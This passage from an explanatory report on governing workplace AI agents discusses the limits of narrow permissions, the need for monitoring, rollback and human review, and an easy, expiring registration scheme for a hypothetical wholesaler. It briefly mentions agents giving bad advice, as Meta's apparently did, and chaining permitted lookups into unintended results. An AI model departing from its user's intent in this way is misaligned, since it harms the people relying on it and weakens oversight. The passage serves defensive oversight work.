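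This method cannot control everything an agent does. An agent may summarise a contract wrongly, give a colleague bad advice as Meta's did, or combine many permitted lookups into something nobody intended. One commenter pointed out that every identity can be known and every authorisation valid while the agent still departs from what its user meant. These cases require monitoring, rollback and human review. Narrow permissions still matter because they limit the damage a misbehaving agent can do, but they do not replace these other controls. Biometric Update quotes NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient."

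### Controls that staff avoid

The remaining objection is that strict rules push employees towards agents the company cannot see. Okta's survey, described earlier, partly supports this, since over half of the employees who used unapproved AI tools found the approval process too slow or difficult. NIST concludes that for consumers the secure way must also be the easy way, or people will keep sharing their passwords with agents. The same reasoning applies to busy employees.

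A company can make enrolment easy and still control the riskier agents. The wholesaler could let any employee register a read-only agent in a few minutes, using a template that records the employee as owner and gives the agent its own identity. The registration would expire after 30 days. Only agents that change records or read sensitive data would need approval. The drawback is that the directory would fill with short-lived entries, though expiry would clear out those that nobody renews.

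If the wholesaler starts refusing unlisted agents on the day it announces the registry, employees have a reason to hide theirs. Giving them a few weeks first to register existing agents without blame, in line with the NCSC's advice, should bring more agents to light.

The evidence for the objection is limited, because Okta asked employees for their reasons but did not measure what happened when a company tightened its rules. The wholesaler could test the objection by applying a new rule in one department and comparing it with another for three months. If searches find more unenrolled agents in the first department, or enrolment there falls while spending on model providers rises, the rule is probably leading employees to hide their agents.
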